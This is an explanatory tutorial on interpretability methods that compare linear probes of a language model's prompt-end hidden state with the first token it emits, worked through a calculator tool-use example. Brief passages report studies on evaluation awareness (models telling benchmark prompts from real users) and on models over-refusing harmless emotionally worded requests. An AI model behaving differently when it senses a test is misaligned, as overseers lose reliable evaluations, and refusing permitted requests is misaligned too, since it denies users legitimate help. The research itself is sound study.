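# Comparing what a language model knows at the end of the prompt with the first action token it emits

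## From the last prompt token to the first emitted token

A large language model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a control symbol. By the end of the prompt, the model has computed a list of a few thousand numbers that alone determines the score of every possible first token. Researchers use this list in two ways. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to estimate what information the list contains about the task, such as whether the model could solve it without help. They also look at the token scores, which show what the model is about to do. Comparing the results shows where the model's actions don't match the information it holds. Both methods require access to the model's internal numbers, so most of this research uses open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

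In the running example, a user asks a model with access to a calculator for 867 × 671. The model can open a call to the calculator or start writing an answer itself. The correct answer is 581,757. The question comes from a set of 4,000 arithmetic questions that Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) put to four open-weight models in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*. The numbers below are for one of those models, Qwen3-8B from Alibaba's Qwen team.

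### What the model computes before it writes

Software first wraps the question in a template. According to *Key Concepts* in Qwen's documentation, the template starts with a system message that describes the available functions, followed by the user's question and a short prefix that opens the assistant's turn. A tokenizer then splits this text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which has 151,669 entries according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The prompt end is the last token of the formatted prompt. It belongs to the prefix, so it is the same token whether the user asks for 867 × 671 or 21 + 59, and only the numbers that the model computes at that position differ.

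Each token starts as a vector that the model looks up in a table. Qwen3-8B passes these vectors through 36 layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a layer as two additions to the vector at each position. An attention block gathers information from that position and earlier ones and adds the result. A feed-forward block then transforms the vector without using other positions and adds its own result. The vector at a given layer and position is the hidden state. Because attention can't use later positions, the last prompt token is the only one in the prompt whose hidden state can draw on the entire prompt, including both factors and the description of the calculator.

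After the last layer, Qwen3 normalises the hidden state with RMSNorm, which divides the state by its root mean square, so that its overall size no longer matters, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. The model's output matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the dot product of that vector with the normalised state is the token's logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Under greedy decoding, the model emits the token with the highest probability, which is also the token with the highest logit because softmax preserves their order. Cheng and colleagues decoded greedily when they recorded tool calls. If they had sampled instead, the same hidden state could have led to a tool call on one run and a direct answer on the next.

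The first emitted token does not always determine the model's action. In Qwen3's thinking mode, the model writes out its reasoning before it replies, so the first token only opens that reasoning. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studies reasoning models of this kind and treats the first token after the reasoning as the decision. The running example keeps thinking off, but the Qwen team warns that a message containing a tool call may also contain other text, so a model can write a sentence before calling the calculator.

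### The logit margin

Suppose the decoder may emit only two tokens: A, which opens a tool call, and B, which begins a direct answer. Write *h* for the normalised final hidden state at the prompt end, *w*(A) and *w*(B) for the two tokens' vectors in the output matrix, and *z*(A) and *z*(B) for their logits. The logit margin is

*m* = *z*(A) − *z*(B) = *w*(A)·*h* − *w*(B)·*h* = *u*·*h*, where *u* = *w*(A) − *w*(B).

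The vector *u* is the readout direction. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for any weighted sum of output vectors, and the margin is the case with weights +1 and −1. The margin *m* is the projection of the state on *u*, scaled by the length of *u*, so no other part of the state affects it. The model opens the tool call if *m* is positive and answers directly if *m* is negative. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) states the same result for yes/no questions, where the sign of the margin determines the answer if the decoder can choose only between the two answer tokens. The probability of A is 1/(1 + e^(−*m*)), so it also depends on the size of the margin.

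A toy example with vectors of three numbers instead of a few thousand shows this. Let *w*(A) = (2, 1, 0) and *w*(B) = (0, 1, 1), so that *u* = (2, 0, −1). A prompt that leaves the state at (1, 1, 0) gives logits of 3 and 1, a margin of 2, and a probability of 0.88 for the tool call. Another prompt might leave the state at (1, −1, 0). Changing the sign of the second coordinate lowers both logits by 2, to 1 and −1, so the margin is still 2 and the probability is still 0.88. Adding the same amount to every logit never changes the softmax output, which is why *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) treats only differences between logits as meaningful.

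RMSNorm does not change the sign of the margin because it divides by a positive number. Some models add a fixed bias to each logit, which shifts every margin by the same constant.

A real vocabulary has more than two tokens, so a direct answer to 867 × 671 might begin with a digit, "The", or something else. Cheng and colleagues therefore compare the tool token's score with that of the highest-scoring other token on each prompt. The sign of that margin still matches what greedy decoding does, but the readout direction now varies between prompts, depending on which other token scores highest.

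### What a probe adds

A linear probe does the same kind of arithmetic with different weights. It computes a score *s* = *w*·*h* + *b* from a hidden state and usually converts the score to a probability. To fit one, researchers run the model on many prompts for which they have the knowledge label, save the hidden states, and adjust *w* and *b* to match the probabilities to the labels as closely as possible. This doesn't change the language model's own parameters. They then test the probe on prompts not used for fitting. For the calculator, Cheng and colleagues used a label that records whether the model needs the tool, and kept 30% of the questions for testing. The same classifier becomes an action probe when researchers fit it to an action label, such as whether the model will call the tool.

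Training the language model fixed the readout direction, while fitting the probe selects whichever direction best separates the labels. In the toy case above, a probe with weights (0, 1, 0) gives the first prompt a score of 1 and the second a score of −1, although their margins are equal. The probe's direction is at right angles to *u*. A state with thousands of coordinates has thousands of mutually perpendicular directions, and the margin uses only one of them. A probe can therefore find the label in a state whose margin does not reflect it. Cheng and colleagues found that the directions of the probe for tool need and the probe for the tool call were close to perpendicular in the late layers at the end of the prompt.

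Both probes and the model's output matrix can also be applied to an earlier layer. Applying the output matrix there is called the logit lens, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the ordinary output formula with the state after an intermediate layer in place of the final one. Its results often differ from a probe's at the same layer. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave eight models yes/no questions about cause and effect whose premises contradict common sense, such as that smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe at the last prompt token recovered the answer that the premises support at least 96.9% of the time in every model. The logit lens, applied to the intermediate state, recovered it 50.0 to 58.3% of the time, where guessing gives about 50%. The set had only 80 questions, but the gap is too large to be due to sampling chance.

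Part of the reason is that later layers have yet to process an intermediate state. They may convert the information in it into token scores, or they may leave it unchanged. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, points out that the output matrix is one specific projection, so being aligned with it is a narrower property than being linearly decodable. Another reason is that the logit lens applies the final normalisation to states that the model never normalises that way. Billa tried a version with a learned correction and found that answers became readable two to five layers earlier, but still well after a nonlinear probe had detected them. A nonlinear probe does more computation of its own, which may account for some of the remaining gap.

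Results for tool use are similar. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) uses average hidden states at the last prompt token to derive a direction for choosing one tool over another. It compares this direction at every layer with one built from the output vectors of the tools' names, and concludes that part of the choice happens before the output layer.

### What "knows" means

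Villuri and colleagues define "knowing" in a way that can be measured. A model knows a label at a given layer to the degree that a linear observer can predict the label from the hidden state at that layer, and it expresses the label to the degree that the emitted answer predicts it. Knowledge in this sense depends on the layer and the type of observer.

The observer has to be simple because one with unlimited computing power would not need the hidden state. It could multiply 867 by 671, or simulate the whole model, from the prompt alone, and every model would then "know" everything that follows from its prompt. Limiting the observer to a weighted sum tests whether the model has already computed the result and left it in an accessible form.

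Villuri and colleagues also note that each step from final state to margin to answer can lose information but not add it. The best possible prediction from the final state is therefore at least as good as the best from the margin, which is at least as good as the best from the answer. A probe fitted to a limited number of examples can still do worse than the margin.

The definition does not mention belief or awareness. Cheng and colleagues use both words for what their probe detects, though they describe its result as correlational. Ding and Zhang are stricter. They say that a state encodes an answer only if the probe recovers it, the same probe gives the opposite answer when cause and effect are swapped, and control directions of the same shape stay at chance. They add that even this does not amount to human-style understanding. The definition also does not require the model to use the information,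 since a probe can decode something that has no influence on the next token. In the running example, a probe might do well just by detecting that both factors have three digits. That would still count as knowing that the calculator is needed, which is a good reason to remember the definition when someone claims that models know more than they say.

### Four quantities and two scores

The comparison needs four quantities for each prompt.

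| Quantity | For 867 × 671 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge label | "Needed" if the model gets the product wrong at least once in ten tries without the calculator | Separate runs of the model |
| Probe score | Estimated probability that the label is "needed" | A trained classifier reading a hidden state |
| Logit margin | Logit of the tool token minus logit of the best other token | The model's output layer |
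| Emitted action | Tool call or direct answer | The token the model emits |

The label and the action are binary, while the probe score and the margin are continuous, so researchers use one measure for rankings and another for yes/no agreement.

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. For example, imagine that a probe scores two prompts that need a calculator at 0.9 and 0.4, and three that don't at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a prompt that needs the calculator with one that doesn't. The prompt that needs it scores higher in five of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), probes for tool need at the last prompt token reach AUCs of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models.

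MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, measures agreement between two yes/no variables. With TP, TN, FP and FN for true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives, it is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

Cheng and colleagues' counts for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic show why accuracy alone is an inadequate measure. The model needed the calculator on 578 of the 4,000 questions and called it on 438 of those. Of the 3,422 questions it could solve alone, it called the calculator on 1,526 and answered 1,896 directly. Its action matched the label on 58% of all questions, and its MCC was about 0.22. A model that never called the calculator would match the label on 86% of questions without distinguishing between questions that needed it and those that didn't. Its MCC would be undefined because the denominator is zero, though software commonly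 reports it as 0, the value for chance.

Computing an MCC from a continuous score requires a cut-off, and the choice of cut-off can change the result a lot. With the five invented scores, calling everything above 0.5 "needed" gives an MCC of 0.17. Lowering the cut-off to 0.35 raises the MCC to 0.67, while the AUC stays at 0.83.

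## How to label what the model knows

AUC and MCC both measure how well a reading matches a label, so what a high value shows depends on the label. Suppose researchers fit two probes to Qwen3-8B's hidden states for problems such as 867 × 671, one to predict whether the product exceeds 500,000 and the other to predict whether the model can compute it unaided. If the first probe does well, the states carry the rough size of the answer, whereas if the second does well, they carry something that predicts the model's success.

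The choice of label has changed results in research on tool use. Cheng and colleagues note that earlier studies took labels from human annotators or a strong language model, and mostly covered obvious cases such as fetching the weather or paraphrasing a paragraph. Those studies reported that hidden states almost perfectly separate cases that need a tool from cases that don't. But a probe can sort obvious cases by topic, without any information about what a particular model can do. When Cheng and colleagues based the label on each model's own success, they found a clear separation for most models on arithmetic but a weaker one on factual questions.

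### Keeping the label apart from the action

If the label records what the model did, the knowledge probe is really an action probe, and it will agree with the action however little the model knows. The same problem can be harder to notice when researchers ask yes/no questions and label each one by whether the model's reply was correct. When the correct answer is yes, the model is correct only if it says yes. So if yes is correct for 90% of the questions, the label matches the action "said yes" on exactly 90% of them, even for a model that answers at random.

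Cheng and colleagues label what the model knows using runs without the calculator, and they record its action in a separate run with the calculator. If the calculator had been available in the labelling runs, a correct answer might have reflected the model's decision to call it rather than what the model knew.

In *REIN*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) train models to say "I don't know" to questions beyond their ability. They sample 16 replies to each question and treat it as beyond the model's ability if none of them is correct. An "I don't know" counts as not correct, so a question the model could answer would still get this label if the model declined all 16 times. A study of whether models decline when they should therefore needs labelling runs in which the model has to answer. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* does this by forcing a direct answer without tools and labelling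 the task by whether that answer is right.

### Dataset answers and labels exact by construction

The simplest label is the dataset's correct answer, such as "true" or "false" for a statement. Villuri and colleagues cite Azaria and Mitchell, who trained classifiers on hidden states in 2023 to detect false statements. A dataset label requires no extra runs and does not depend on the tested model's behaviour. When the action is an answer, researchers can compare it directly with the answer the probe recovers.

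The label records what is true in the world, so any claim about what the model knows depends on how accurately the probe predicts that label. If the probe fails, the model may never have learned the fact, or it may encode it in a form that a linear probe can't recover. Errors in the dataset also limit how well any probe can score. No dataset can supply one correct label for whether 867 × 671 needs a calculator, because a strong model may be able to solve it without one when a weak model can't.

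Researchers can remove most labelling errors by generating the items themselves. Villuri and colleagues started with 600 valid conclusions, made by applying each of 30 logical structures to 20 subject areas. For every conclusion they added a false alternative that differs by one change in meaning, such as a reversed claim or two swapped names. A language model wrote these alternatives, so their labels depend on the independent check that followed. The researchers made another 503 alternatives using fixed rules, such as negating the main clause, which guarantees that the result doesn't follow as long as the premises are consistent.

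Their second task describes an ant's moves on a grid and proposes a final position, which the reader can check by adding up the moves. Each false position is the true endpoint of another path, so the coordinates alone don't show whether the proposed position is correct. On paths of four to six steps, the probe's AUC for a 0.6-billion-parameter model was only 0.58. Although the labels were exact, the model had apparently not computed the answers.

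Researchers can also ensure that a model doesn't know an answer by making up the subject of the question. The hard factual tasks in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* are about fictional entities and invented events, so a model can't have learned the answers in training, though it might occasionally guess one correctly.

Constructed items can contain unintended clues to the label. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) compares clean contexts with versions that contain a corrupted value, and notes that the corruption makes digits, units, magnitude and length partly correlate with the label. To see how much this matters, it tests the probe on a type of error left out of training.

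### Labels from the model's own success

Cheng and colleagues label every question separately for each model. They ask the model each question ten times with no tool available, at temperature 0.7. The decoder divides the logits by the temperature before softmax, so a value of 0.7 favours high-scoring tokens more than the model's unmodified probabilities do, but still allows the ten answers to differ. The label is "unnecessary" if all ten answers are correct and "necessary" if any is wrong.

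The four main models are Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The number before "B" is the approximate number of parameters in billions. Cheng and colleagues repeated the probing on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

The 4,000 arithmetic questions come from 13 templates in fixed proportions. A quarter are easy, such as 21 + 59 or the remainder of 562 divided by 8. Another 31% are short but use larger numbers, including 280 products of two three-digit numbers like 867 × 671. The remaining 44% take several steps, from (67 + 68) × (52 − 88) to sums and differences of up to 39 one-digit numbers. The factual questions are the 817 items of TruthfulQA, a dataset that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. For these, the tool is a search engine.

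| Model | Arithmetic labelled "necessary" | TruthfulQA labelled "necessary" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.4% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 20.9% | 31.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 40.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 52.1% | 27.2% |

On arithmetic, the weakest model needs the calculator more than three times as often as the strongest. On TruthfulQA, the models fail at similar rates but on partly different questions, and a single label per question would hide that difference.

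Any label of this kind also depends on how answers are graded. An, Lou and colleagues (2026) warn in *Purging the Gray Zone* that lucky guesses and formatting failures put questions in the wrong group. Villuri and colleagues found that grading by keywords can by itself create a probe signal.

### Why more runs make the label stricter

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability *p* on each run, independently of the other runs. All *N* answers are then correct with probability *p*^*N*. One wrong answer is enough to make the label "necessary", so the question gets that label with probability 1 − *p*^*N*, which increases with each extra run.

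| Success rate per run | "Necessary" with 5 runs | With 10 runs | With 15 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 10% | 14% |
| 95% | 23% | 40% | 54% |
| 90% | 41% | 65% | 79% |
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

The number of runs therefore implicitly sets a tolerated failure rate. The two labels are equally likely at a failure rate of 13% with five runs, 6.7% with ten and 4.5% with fifteen. Near these rates, a second set of runs could easily reverse the label. Even ten correct answers out of ten rule out only failure rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence.

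Cheng and colleagues measured the effect of the number of runs by relabelling both datasets. On TruthfulQA, the share of questions labelled "necessary", averaged across the four models, rose from 22.5% with five runs to 28.2% with ten and 31.4% with fifteen. On arithmetic, it rose from 26.2% to 32.0% and 34.7%.

These increases also give a minimum for the share of questions that a model solves only some of the time. A question that the model always or never solves keeps its label at any *N*. If the model solves a question with probability *p* on each run, where *p* is between 0 and 1, the label depends partly on luck, and going from five runs to fifteen raises the probability of "necessary" by *p*^5 − *p*^15. This rise is at most 0.385, when *p* is about 0.90. The increase of 8.9 percentage points on TruthfulQA therefore requires at least 23% of the questions, averaged over the models, to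 be ones that the model solves only some of the time, and the increase on arithmetic requires at least 22%.

Temperature had less effect. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the average share from 28.0% to 28.4% on TruthfulQA and from 29.9% to 33.3% on arithmetic. Cheng and colleagues conclude that their qualitative findings don't depend on particular settings. But the test covers only the labels, so it doesn't show whether probes fitted to the alternative labels would give the same results.

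Huang and colleagues use almost the opposite rule, counting a question as within the model's ability if the model answers it correctly at least once in 16 runs. A question that the model solves half the time will almost certainly count as within its ability under this rule and as "necessary" under Cheng and colleagues' rule. More runs make a question more likely to count as within the model's ability, since each run is another chance to succeed, whereas they have the opposite effect under Cheng and colleagues' rule. Huang and colleagues caution that 16 failures don't prove the model lacks the knowledge. At 95% confidence, 16 failures show only that the model's success rate is below about 17%.

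The right rule for labeling what a model knows depends on the claim. A user deciding whether to trust a model's unaided multiplication cares about reliability, so it makes sense to count occasional failures against the model. A single correct answer is better evidence for the claim that a model stores an obscure fact, provided the model is unlikely to guess it. On yes/no questions, a single correct answer is useless as evidence, because a model that guesses at random will almost always be right at least once in 16 tries.

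Another option is to discard mixed questions, which the model answers correctly in some samples and incorrectly in others. An and colleagues' main method labels each question from a single greedy answer, but they also test a variant of an earlier method that keeps only questions with ten correct or ten incorrect samples. Discarding mixed questions makes the labels cleaner but removes the questions where it is hardest to choose between answering and getting help, so a probe may perform better on the remaining questions than it would in use. Publishing the number of correct answers for each question would let others apply their own labeling rules.

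### From failing sometimes to not knowing

The label describes whole answers, whereas the probe uses a state computed before the answer begins. The product of 867 and 671 has six digits. If a model gets each digit right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole product right 89% of the time. The chance of ten correct products is only 30%, so the label will probably be "necessary". Yet the model may have a sound procedure for multiplication and still get the fourth digit wrong, well after the end of the prompt. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* has a category for such failures, with tasks such as tracing a 20-iteration algorithm. In these tasks the model has the rules and all the information it needs, but errors accumulate over the steps.

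The state at the end of the prompt need not represent any of this. It has to support the choice of the first token, and the model computes new states for every later one. It might still contain a forecast of whether the answer will be correct, because long expressions and large factors tend to cause errors. A successful probe is evidence of such a forecast, but the forecast may reflect only how hard the question looks, rather than a representation of the model's own inability.

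A probe at the end of the prompt can predict at most the model's success rate on a problem, not which runs will succeed, because every run from the same prompt starts from the same hidden state. The probe would give all of those runs the same score, so its AUC within a problem would be exactly 0.5. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) distinguishes passing from failing attempts at the same problem by using hidden states from the response. It does this for diffusion language models, which refine many tokens together instead of writing strictly from left to right.

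The decoding settings differ too, since Cheng and colleagues sampled the labelling answers but decoded the tool decision greedily. A model whose greedy answer to a question is always correct could still fail once in ten samples. They would then label the tool necessary for that question, although a system that always decoded greedily would never need it.

On TruthfulQA, a model may give the same popular misconception ten times, a stable wrong answer that may come with no sign of uncertainty for a probe to find. The label "necessary" fits insofar as the model needs correcting, but it is weaker evidence that a search would help, because the rule doesn't depend on whether the model succeeds with the tool.

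### Asking the model instead

Asking a model whether it needs help might be a simpler alternative to the probe, because it requires no hidden states or trained classifier. Cheng and colleagues tried this on the same questions. They first told the model to decide whether it needed an external tool and to reply only yes or no, and then told it to answer the original question.

The replies matched the success-based labels poorly. On arithmetic, the MCC ranged from 0.07 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.23 for Qwen3-4B. On TruthfulQA, it ranged from −0.04 to 0.19 for three models and was undefined for Llama-3.1-8B, which answered no to all 817 questions. In the labelling runs, Llama-3.1-8B had failed at least once on 228 of those questions. For comparison, on arithmetic the probes for tool need exceeded 0.4 across many layers for most models.

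Asking also changed what the models did next. Compared with the original prompt, the tool decision changed on 18% to 49% of arithmetic questions and 21% to 35% of TruthfulQA questions. Llama-3.1-8B called the search tool on 220 TruthfulQA questions when it received them directly, but made no calls after replying no. Its replies and actions then agreed perfectly, but a researcher who saw only that agreement would miss the change in behaviour.

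Adding an instruction to assess whether a tool is needed changes the prompt, and therefore the hidden state and token scores at its end. The model's reply then becomes context for the next step, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. Asking in a separate copy of the conversation would leave the original action unaffected, but the answer would still come from a model assessing itself, whereas the action came from a model trying to solve the problem.

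Asking for a longer assessment can be more disruptive. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, instructing Llama-3.1-8B to reason about whether it needed a tool before acting cut its accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2%. The model wrote that it would call a tool but never produced a valid call.

However, the comparison between asking and probing somewhat favours probing, because Cheng and colleagues fitted the probe to thousands of labelled arithmetic questions and made no such adjustment to the yes/no reply. The reply is also an action with its own logit margin. A model that always answers "no" might still give "yes" a relatively higher score on questions it can't solve, and an MCC computed from the replies alone would miss this. Huang and colleagues tested a graded form of self-assessment called P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct. On GSM8K, a set of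 school mathematics problems, P(True) separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.85 for the level of agreement among 16 sampled answers. Graded self-assessment is therefore informative, but P(True) can't replace a reading at the end of the prompt because it is calculated for an answer the model has already written.

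## Fitting the knowledge probe at the end of the prompt

A probe at the end of the prompt predicts whether the model can answer a question before the model has written anything. Kadavath and colleagues developed an early predictor of this kind in 2022 by training language models to estimate the probability that they know the answer to a question, without seeing a proposed answer. Later researchers left the language model unchanged and fitted a small classifier to its hidden states. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) cites two examples from 2024. Gottesman and Geva estimated a model's knowledge from its internal states, and Han and colleagues used a probe in place of an uncertainty measure that requires several sampled answers.

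### The recipe

These steps fit a probe for tool need to Qwen3-8B:

1. Format each question with the chat template, including the calculator's description and the assistant prefix, exactly as in the run that records the model's action.
2. Run the model on each prompt without generating a reply, and save the hidden state at the prompt end after each of the 36 layers. For 4,000 questions this gives 144,000 vectors of 4,096 numbers, or about 1.2 gigabytes at two bytes per number.
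3. Set aside a test set, keeping closely related questions together.
4. Compute the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate over the training questions. Subtract the mean from every value, in the training and test sets alike, and divide by the standard deviation.
5. Fit a logistic regression with an L2 penalty, using cross-validation within the training set to choose the layer and the strength of the penalty.
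6. Refit the chosen version on the whole training set and score the test set once.
7. Draw groups of related test questions at random with replacement and recompute the score, at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is a confidence interval.

For *K* training questions, let *z*ₖ be the standardised state for question *k*, and let *y*ₖ be 1 if the model needs the tool and 0 otherwise. The fit minimises

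*L* = −(1/*K*) Σ [*y*ₖ log *p*ₖ + (1 − *y*ₖ) log(1 − *p*ₖ)] + λ‖*w*‖², where *p*ₖ = 1/(1 + e^(−(*w*·*z*ₖ + *b*))).

The first term is the cross-entropy. If the model needs the tool, a predicted probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss and a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most. The second term is the L2 penalty, which grows with the squared weights and so discourages large weights. Cheng and colleagues minimise the first term alone. The scikit-learn library sets the strength of the penalty through a constant *C*, with a smaller *C* giving a stronger penalty.

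The penalty treats all weights alike, so it only makes sense if the coordinates have similar scales. These scales differ greatly between models. Sadeghi and Becker found that the average variance of a coordinate within a class was about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model.

Standardising also changes the coordinates in which the weights apply. *EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that dividing each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation gives the probe's direction in the model's own coordinates. If the fitted weights are (1, 1) and the standard deviations are 0.1 and 10, the direction is (10, 0.1). This is very different from (1, 1), so any angle measured from the undivided weights would be wrong.

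Fitting the probe on the vectors that enter the first layer is a quick check on the code. In Qwen3, the last token of the prefix starts from the same vector whatever the question, so a probe fitted on that vector must have an AUC of exactly 0.5. Any other value means the code is reading the wrong position.

### Which token to read

A probe could read the prompt end, which is the last token of the assistant prefix, or the last token of the user's text. For 867 × 671, the user's last token might be the final digit or a question mark. The hidden state at that token can also include information from the whole question, but a comparison with the logit margin has to use the prompt end.

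Miao and colleagues compared the end of the user's text with the end of the prefix while studying why emotional wording makes models refuse harmless requests. At each position, they fitted logistic probes to predict whether the model would refuse or comply, using 256 underlying requests and five-fold cross-validation that never split a request between training and test. At the layer they selected, moving the probe to the end of the prefix raised the AUC from 0.988 to 0.998 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 0.981 to 0.990 in Qwen3-8B. The end of the prefix did better at every layer from 15 onwards in the Llama model and from 18 onwards in the Qwen model, though the end of the user's text did marginally better in earlier layers.

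Miao and colleagues selected the layer by its score at the end of the prefix, which slightly favours that position, though its advantage in all later layers suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. A bigger limitation is that refusing is an action. The state that produces the first token is unsurprisingly the best predictor of what the model does, but it may not be the best predictor of what the model knows. Cheng and colleagues fitted probes for tool need at each of the last 20 tokens. On TruthfulQA, the MCC passed 0.4 only close to the last token, in the middle and late layers of the Llama models.

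Researchers can also pool information from several tokens. Sadeghi and Becker compared using the last token alone with two kinds of pooling. Max pooling scores every token with the direction fitted at the last token and keeps the highest score. Mean pooling averages the hidden states and refits the direction to the averages. They tested all three on answers labelled true or false, and on restaurant and shop reviews labelled positive or negative.

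| Label | Model | AUC at last token | Change with max pooling | Change with mean pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.957 | −0.051 | −0.016 |
| True or false | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.957 | −0.092 | −0.007 |
| True or false | Gemma-3-12B | 0.969 | −0.101 | −0.013 |
| Positive or negative | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.983 | −0.043 | +0.006 |
| Positive or negative | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.968 | −0.078 | +0.015 |
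| Positive or negative | Gemma-3-12B | 0.982 | −0.054 | +0.009 |

The last token was significantly better in eight of the twelve comparisons and never significantly worse. Max pooling was at a disadvantage because its direction came from a different position. The texts were also finished statements and reviews without a chat template, so the last token belonged to the text rather than to an assistant prefix.

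Scores computed from the last token can be close to chance in most layers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) tested whether the hidden states of six models distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user messages. In Llama-3.3-Nemotron-49B, the AUC at the last token was about 0.8 in the first few layers and close to 0.5 in the rest. Averaging over all prompt tokens gave an AUC of about 0.3 in the middle and late layers, which means the scores separated the two kinds of prompt, but in the opposite order from the one expected.

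Heidari and colleagues suggest that this model's training may have spread the information over more tokens. The probe could also be the cause, because the researchers derived its direction from 16 pairs of prompts written for the purpose, then applied it to benchmark questions and user messages they hadn't used to fit it. A score near 0.5 shows that this direction doesn't work at the last token, but a logistic regression fitted to labelled last-token states might find one that does.

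### Three kinds of probe

The simplest probe is the difference of class means. It subtracts the average state of the negative examples from that of the positive ones, and scores a new state by its dot product with that difference. It has nothing to tune, and a few examples can be enough if they are well matched. Heidari and colleagues used pairs that described the same task and differed only in whether the model was supposedly dealing with a user or an evaluator, so most of the unrelated variation cancelled out.

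The difference of means doesn't account for how much the states vary within each class. Suppose the class means differ by 1 in each of two independent, normally distributed coordinates, whose standard deviations within a class are 0.5 and 5. The difference of means weights the coordinates equally, although the second adds much more noise than the first, and the AUC is 0.61. Dividing each difference by the coordinate's variance changes the weights to 4 and 0.04, which raises the AUC to 0.92.

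Fisher's discriminant extends this correction to correlated coordinates by using the direction Σ⁻¹Δ, where Δ is the difference of means and Σ is the covariance of the states within a class. Sadeghi and Becker used (Σ + *cI*)⁻¹Δ, where *I* is the identity matrix, and varied *c*. A very large *c* gives the direction of the difference of means, while a small *c* corrects strongly for the covariance. In all three models and for both labels, the AUC peaked at 0.96 to 0.98 when *c* was close to the average variance per coordinate. The difference of means reached only 0.60 to 0.89, though directions closer to it were better for steering.

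Logistic regression makes a similar correction without computing a covariance matrix. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, it approaches Fisher's direction as the number of examples grows. It needs a well-chosen penalty and more labelled examples than the difference of means does. It's the natural default for a knowledge probe because it's still a weighted sum but usually ranks items much better than the difference of means.

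A small neural network can also detect combinations of features that no weighted sum captures. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fitted networks with one hidden layer to states at the end of the prompt to predict properties of the whole upcoming reply, such as its length and whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question correctly. They tried 11 widths from 1 to 1,024 units. Performance levelled off before 128 units on every task, and at around 8 units for answer correctness. Wider networks sometimes overfitted. For a state of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe has 4,097 parameters, a network with 8 units has about 33,000, and one with 1,024 units has about 4.2 million.

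When a more powerful probe succeeds, it is weaker evidence that the model has the answer ready, because the probe may be computing the last step itself. Suppose a probe has to predict whether the result is positive for expressions such as (67 + 68) × (52 − 88), from Cheng and colleagues' arithmetic set. Suppose also that the model stores the sign of each bracket as +1 or −1 in its own coordinate but hasn't combined them. The result is positive when the two signs match. If all four combinations are equally common, any weighted sum of the two coordinates has an AUC of 0.5. A neural network probe with two hidden units can compute the absolute value of their sum, which is 2 when the signs match and 0 when they don't, so its AUC is 1. Its success would show only that the model had worked out the sign of each bracket, because the probe itself combines them.

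However, a low linear score doesn't prove that the model lacks the information, because later layers are nonlinear and can use information that a linear probe misses. It's therefore reasonable to base the claim about knowledge on the linear probe and also report the score of a small neural network probe. If only the neural network probe succeeds, the model may have the information needed to work out the answer without having combined it.

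### Choosing the layer without using the test set

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) tested whether a model's hidden state at the end of a programming prompt predicts whether its code will work. The study ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on 444 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with automatic tests. The label for each task was whether the model's first program passed the tests, and 178 did. Each task supplied one vector of 2,560 numbers from each of the last eight of the model's 36 layers.

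Fitting a probe at every layer, scoring them all on the test set and reporting the best gives a score that is partly luck. A test set with a fifth of the tasks has about 36 passes and 53 failures, and the AUC of a useless probe on it has a standard deviation of about 0.063 around 0.5. The best of eight independent useless probes, one per layer, would average 0.59. With five penalty strengths at each layer, the best of the 40 probes would average 0.64.

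The more probes are compared, the higher the best score will be by chance. Cheng and colleagues' sweep over 20 positions and 36 layers of Qwen3-8B covers 720 probes. On the roughly 245 TruthfulQA questions in the test set, the best of 720 independent probes with no predictive power would reach an MCC of about 0.20. Neighbouring layers and positions hold similar states, so the real inflation would be smaller. They also show the whole grid, where the high arithmetic scores form broad regions rather than isolated peaks.

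Di Cicco avoided this inflation with nested cross-validation:

- Set aside 20% of the tasks as an outer test set, keeping the proportion of passes the same.
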